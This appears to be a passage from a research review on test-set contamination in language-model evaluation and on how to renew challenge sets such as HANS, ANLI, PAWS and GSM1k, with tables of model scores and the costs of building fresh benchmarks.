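share kept = (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (accuracy before deletion − chance)

With three labels, chance accuracy is about 33 per cent, so a model that falls from 93 to 63 per cent keeps about half of its margin above chance. The last two columns of the table come from a second experiment, which kept only the nouns and verbs.

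| Model | MNLI, no nouns | New MNLI-style, no nouns | New cue-free, no nouns | New MNLI-style, nouns and verbs only | New cue-free, nouns and verbs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
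| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 50% | 42% | Not tested | Not tested |

When items were damaged, all eight models kept at least as much accuracy on the new MNLI-style items as on MNLI itself. If they had answered damaged MNLI items by remembering the originals, they should have done badly on the new ones. They kept less accuracy on the cue-free items, which were equally new, so the difference depends on the cues rather than on exposure.

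The second experiment, which kept only nouns and verbs, supports this. It removed words such as "not" and "never", which are MNLI's strongest cues, and the MNLI-style items then became the harder ones for every model tested. When the nouns were removed instead, models lost 11 to 28 points less on the MNLI-style items that a simple hypothesis-only classifier got right than on the rest.

The new MNLI-style items exaggerate MNLI's cues, though. The classifier labels 65.5 per cent of them correctly, compared with 54.3 per cent on MNLI and 41.9 per cent on the cue-free items. This may be why models kept more accuracy on the new items than on MNLI, so memorisation could still have contributed slightly to their MNLI accuracy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis say they cannot rule out that the hosted models memorised MNLI. For OLMo, the *n*-gram counts and likelihood scores are further evidence against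 memorisation.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about HANS or ANLI scores. High accuracy on items without nouns suggests that a model uses shortcuts, which is the opposite of what high accuracy on HANS suggests. The experiment shows that shortcuts can explain one kind of apparent robustness on an in-distribution set, but it does not test whether recall raised any model's score on a challenge set.

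The scores on intact items are closer to a robustness comparison, because the cue-free items are a mild challenge set for a model that relies on MNLI's cues. The eight models scored 98 to 100 per cent on the MNLI-style items and 93 to 98 per cent on the cue-free ones, with gaps of 0.8 to 5.0 points. Current prompted models evidently do not need those cues for easy inferences. But the results table for the new items includes no fine-tuned model. RoBERTa might have done just as well, and it would have been easy to test because the researchers had already fine-tuned it on MNLI.

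The public and fresh scores also cannot be compared without that baseline. After correction for a bias towards one answer, OLMo 3 32B scores 90.8 per cent on MNLI and 99.4 per cent on the new MNLI-style items. The new score is 8.6 points higher, probably because the new items are easier. Volunteers agreed with the intended label on 85.6 per cent of the generated items they labelled, and dropping the rest must have removed many of the ambiguous cases that MNLI still contains.

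Most items had a single rater, who typically spent about 21 seconds on each, and no rater was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer than the MNLI-style ones, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis note that a larger set with several labels per item would help.

### GSM1k

The best-known newly written counterpart to a public test set is GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). It contains 1,205 arithmetic word problems that the company Scale AI paid people to write without help from language models. The public set is GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

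Most of the effort went into matching the difficulty of GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to produce a new one with a given number of solution steps. Another person then solved the new problem, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks, and the team then dropped 170 of those so that the remaining answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

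Two tests with people suggest that GSM1k matches GSM8K well. People who tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of a group of five succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems may be slightly easier.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
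| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | −3.8 |

By the published z-scores, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K at the two-sided 5 per cent level, and two did significantly better. (The paper describes its p-values as two-tailed, but they are one-sided.) The scores of the strongest models of the time barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues think these models reason well enough to solve new problems even if they trained on GSM8K. Their main evidence is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and its developer is unlikely to have protected only that model from contamination.

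Zhang and colleagues tested models released before GSM8K on both GSM8K and GSM1k, but the largest GPT-2 solved only 0.9 per cent of GSM8K and 0.7 per cent of GSM1k, so its scores could not have shown a difference in difficulty between the two sets. NLI researchers are better placed to make this comparison because they have old models, such as RoBERTa, that can do the task.

A drop can also have causes other than leaked test items. Developers may train on similar problems, or choose the version of a model that does best on GSM8K. Models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36 (the abstract gives this figure as *r*²). Math-Shepherd's score dropped by 7.2 points although it assigned the text a fairly low probability, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its reward model leaked information about the correct reasoning. The Llemma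 models' scores hardly dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

*Excess Separability* (2026) adds that GSM1k could be harder in some unmatched way, or that models could have adapted to GSM8K's surface conventions. It recommends first checking whether a classifier that uses only surface features can tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the matching probably worked. The same check would suit a renewed challenge set and take very little effort.

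Researchers still use GSM1k. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that general-purpose chat models unexpectedly beat models specialised in reasoning on GSM8K. The chat models scored 2 to 7 per cent lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

Changing the numbers in existing problems takes less work than writing new ones, but the results are less consistent. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), logical errors rose by 6 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and about 1 point for GPT-4o, but fell by 2 points for Llama 3.2 3B. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated a similar test, GSM-Symbolic, with significance tests. Phi-2's score fell from 60.0 to 39.7 per cent, which was significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 69.0 to 61.1 per cent, with a p-value of 0.024 before correction and 0.432 after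 it. Anyone who tests dozens of models on a revised challenge set will find some drops of this size by chance.

### Recent datasets as a substitute

Some robustness studies use recently released datasets instead of writing new items. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses two datasets from 2022, Flipkart (product reviews) and DDXPlus (medical cases with 50 possible diagnoses), because they were newer than ChatGPT's training data, which reportedly ended in 2021. The paper also uses AdvGLUE and round 3 of ANLI, which are older.

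ChatGPT had a clear lead on the older sets. Its error rate on the altered sentiment items in AdvGLUE was 39.9 per cent, against 66.9 for DeBERTa-Large, and on ANLI it was 55.3 against 69.3. On Flipkart, a newer sentiment set, the two models tied with an F1 score of 60.6. One would expect this pattern from contamination, but adversarial selection against BERT-type models would also produce it. ChatGPT did lead on DDXPlus, scoring 20.2 against DeBERTa's 4.5, which was close to the 4.0 expected from guessing. This is weak evidence about fine-tuning, because nobody had fine-tuned DeBERTa on medical cases.

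Neither new dataset is a challenge set or is matched to an older one, and Wang and colleagues used only 331 reviews and 100 medical cases. A new dataset can also contain older text. Shoppers posted the Flipkart reviews before anyone compiled them, so earlier web crawls may have included some of them. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) presents HEntailment, a Hebrew NLI benchmark with the same problem. Its pairs are new, but its builders converted them from five existing Hebrew datasets, so a model may have trained on the premises and on the annotations behind many of the hypotheses.

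Newly written test sets also eventually become old enough that new models may have trained on them. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) still used Flipkart and DDXPlus as out-of-distribution sets in December 2024, two years after their release. By then, a new model could have trained on both.

### Renewing HANS

Later studies have mostly reused the original HANS items. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), for example, presents a suite of shortcut tests in which three of the six sets consist of 3,000 HANS items each. Yet HANS is the easiest of the challenge sets to renew, because a program can put new words into its templates. New templates take more work but test for a different kind of exposure:

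| Source of a high HANS score | Old templates, new words | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of individual items | Falls | Falls |
| Patterns learned from the HANS templates | Stays high | Falls |
| General ability to resist word overlap | Stays high | Stays high |

Zhou and Tan built test sets for all four combinations of old and new words with old and new templates. They used the sets to study BERT models trained on 1 to 16 examples per template, not prompted models. Their data have been public since 2021, but a researcher could reuse the method with a private word list.

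A model whose score does not drop on items with new words may still be contaminated, because what it learned from leaked items may carry over to new ones. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) show in *When Benchmarks Leak* how much can carry over. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions mixed with three copies of some items from a test, then tested it on those items and on others from the same test.

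| Test | Leaked items, clean model | Leaked items, contaminated model | Other items, clean model | Other items, contaminated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 28.7 | 97.6 | 26.9 | 86.1 |
| MMLU | 45.1 | 89.2 | 40.6 | 47.5 |

On TruthfulQA, the unseen items received 86 per cent of the gain, compared with 16 per cent on MMLU. A test using new TruthfulQA questions of the same kind would therefore have missed most of the contamination. HANS is probably closer to TruthfulQA than to MMLU in this respect, because its items are so similar to one another. A leak in pretraining would probably have a smaller effect.

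An unlimited supply of new items doesn't solve the problem either. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested models on Caesar ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places away in the alphabet. With English words and an open-ended prompt, GPT-4o got 82 per cent right for a shift of three, the most common on the web, but 34 per cent for a shift of nine. They attribute the difference to contamination, but it could equally come from more training on the common shift. Results on a version of HANS with new words would be open to the same doubt.

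New templates are the better test, but the number of different templates matters more than the number of sentences generated from them. A model tends to get most items from one template right or most of them wrong. In the extreme case, where it gets all of them right or all of them wrong, a hundred new templates provide only a hundred independent results, however many sentences the program generates. That is enough to detect a drop of about 17 points in one model.

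Linguists' lists of grammatical constructions could supply new templates. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) builds NLI items from such constructions and uses templates to generate the hypotheses. One item pairs the premise "Freshly ground coffee beans filled the room with a seductive, earthy aroma" with the hypothesis "The room did not contain a seductive, earthy aroma". The label is contradiction, which a model could guess from the word "not". A new HANS template would have to avoid that cue and build the hypothesis from the premise's own words.

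### Renewing ANLI

A new ANLI needs recent passages and new writers, who must again try to fool a model. The choice of that target model can create an apparent contamination effect. Suppose RoBERTa scores 45 per cent on the public set, where people selected items that models like it got wrong, and 60 per cent on new items written without a target. A prompted model with no prior exposure scores 75 per cent on both. RoBERTa's drop is minus 15 points and the prompted model's is zero, so the excess drop is 15 points, all of it from selection. (These scores are invented.)

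To measure contamination, the new writers should work against the same kind of RoBERTa models as the original writers did, so that the selection is similar in both sets. The new set will then be as biased against RoBERTa as the old one, so it cannot be used to determine which model is more robust. Targeting the prompted model instead would only reverse the bias, so a robustness comparison needs a target unrelated to either model, or no target at all.

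*VAULT* (2025) replaces the human writers with Llama 4 Scout, which generates hypotheses to fool a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI. Three other language models then vet each item. The method is meant for producing training data. A test set built this way would be biased against RoBERTa, because the generator looks for its errors, and in favor of models like the three vetters, because requiring them all to agree on the label would keep the items that such models get right. For a test, people would have to decide the labels.

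### Renewing PAWS and contrast sets

A new PAWS test set needs new sentences, new word swaps and human judges for every pair. The share of true paraphrases should be the same as in the old set, so that a model's bias towards answering "no" affects both scores equally.

Rewording the old PAWS and HANS pairs would not work, because a free paraphrase would remove the word overlap on which both sets depend. *CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) rewords test items by paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back, then picks versions that differ strongly from the original wording.

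Even on ordinary sets, paraphrasing can change the difficulty. *CLEAN-EVAL*'s developers fine-tuned Llama 2 on the test items themselves, and for comparison on other items from the same dataset:

| Set | Trained on the test items | Trained on other items | Trained on the test items, tested on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 99.7 | 72.0 | 73.7 |
| QQP | 99.0 | 84.0 | 81.0 |
| SNLI | 99.0 | 82.0 | 68.4 |

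On the paraphrased test sets, the contaminated model comes close to the clean score for MNLI and QQP but falls almost 14 points below it for SNLI. Small changes of wording can alter whether one sentence entails another, so some of the original labels may no longer have been correct. The developers checked equivalence with text-davinci-003, which had also written the paraphrases.

In a contrast set, both the originals and the edits have to be new, because remembering an original's label would lower a model's score on the edited item. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) makes old GSM8K arithmetic problems new with an extreme edit. It keeps their wording and numbers but changes what the operators mean, so the remembered solution is wrong. The four models' contamination scores, which ranged from 21 to 78 per cent on GSM8K, all fell to zero on the edited problems.

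Language models can now produce the edits cheaply. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives a prompt for making the smallest change to a premise that produces a chosen label, with the hypothesis left as it is. In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro produced 3,000 edited items, two from each of 1,500 SNLI test items. The originals had been public for years, and people reviewed only a tenth of the edits. The same approach could produce a usable fresh set if the originals were recent film reviews or news passages and a person checked every label. The unedited items would provide the matching in-distribution set.

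Items written by language models may be easier for language models, however. A generator tends to produce inferences that it can classify easily, and a related model may classify them easily too. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis excluded their two generators from the test, but GPT-4o has the same developer as GPT-5.5, and Muse Glimmer has the same developer as Llama 4. Having generators from several companies write equal shares of the items would test for this effect, since a model that benefits from it should score higher on the share written by its own developer's generator.

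### Keeping a set unseen

Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to the providers of commercial models, trusting that providers do not usually train on such data. As a safeguard, they held back a small number of finished problems. If a model later did much better on the problems its provider had received than on the ones held back, that would be a sign of a leak.

A stated training cut-off is not a guarantee either. Musawi and Lu point out that developers can go on training a model on newer data without saying so. The date when researchers queried the model therefore matters as much as the cut-off. Downloadable models have fixed weights, and researchers can test them on their own machines without showing anyone the items. It makes sense to test these models first and to test hosted models last, in a single round.

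While a test set is secret, nobody else can check its labels or repeat the test. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k once three open models from different families had reached 95 per cent, or in June 2025, whichever came first. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked their volunteers not to paste items anywhere online and planned to release the items on publication. Both approaches eventually allow outside checks, but once a set is released, it is fresh only for models that already exist.

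It therefore has to be possible to renew a test set repeatedly, and the price depends mostly on who writes and checks the items. GSM1k cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 per problem in the final set. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis spent $126 on hosted models, including generating the hypotheses, and did not pay their raters. A new HANS would cost little beyond the linguists' time. ANLI would be the most expensive to repeat, because each item can take several attempts and further checks by other people.
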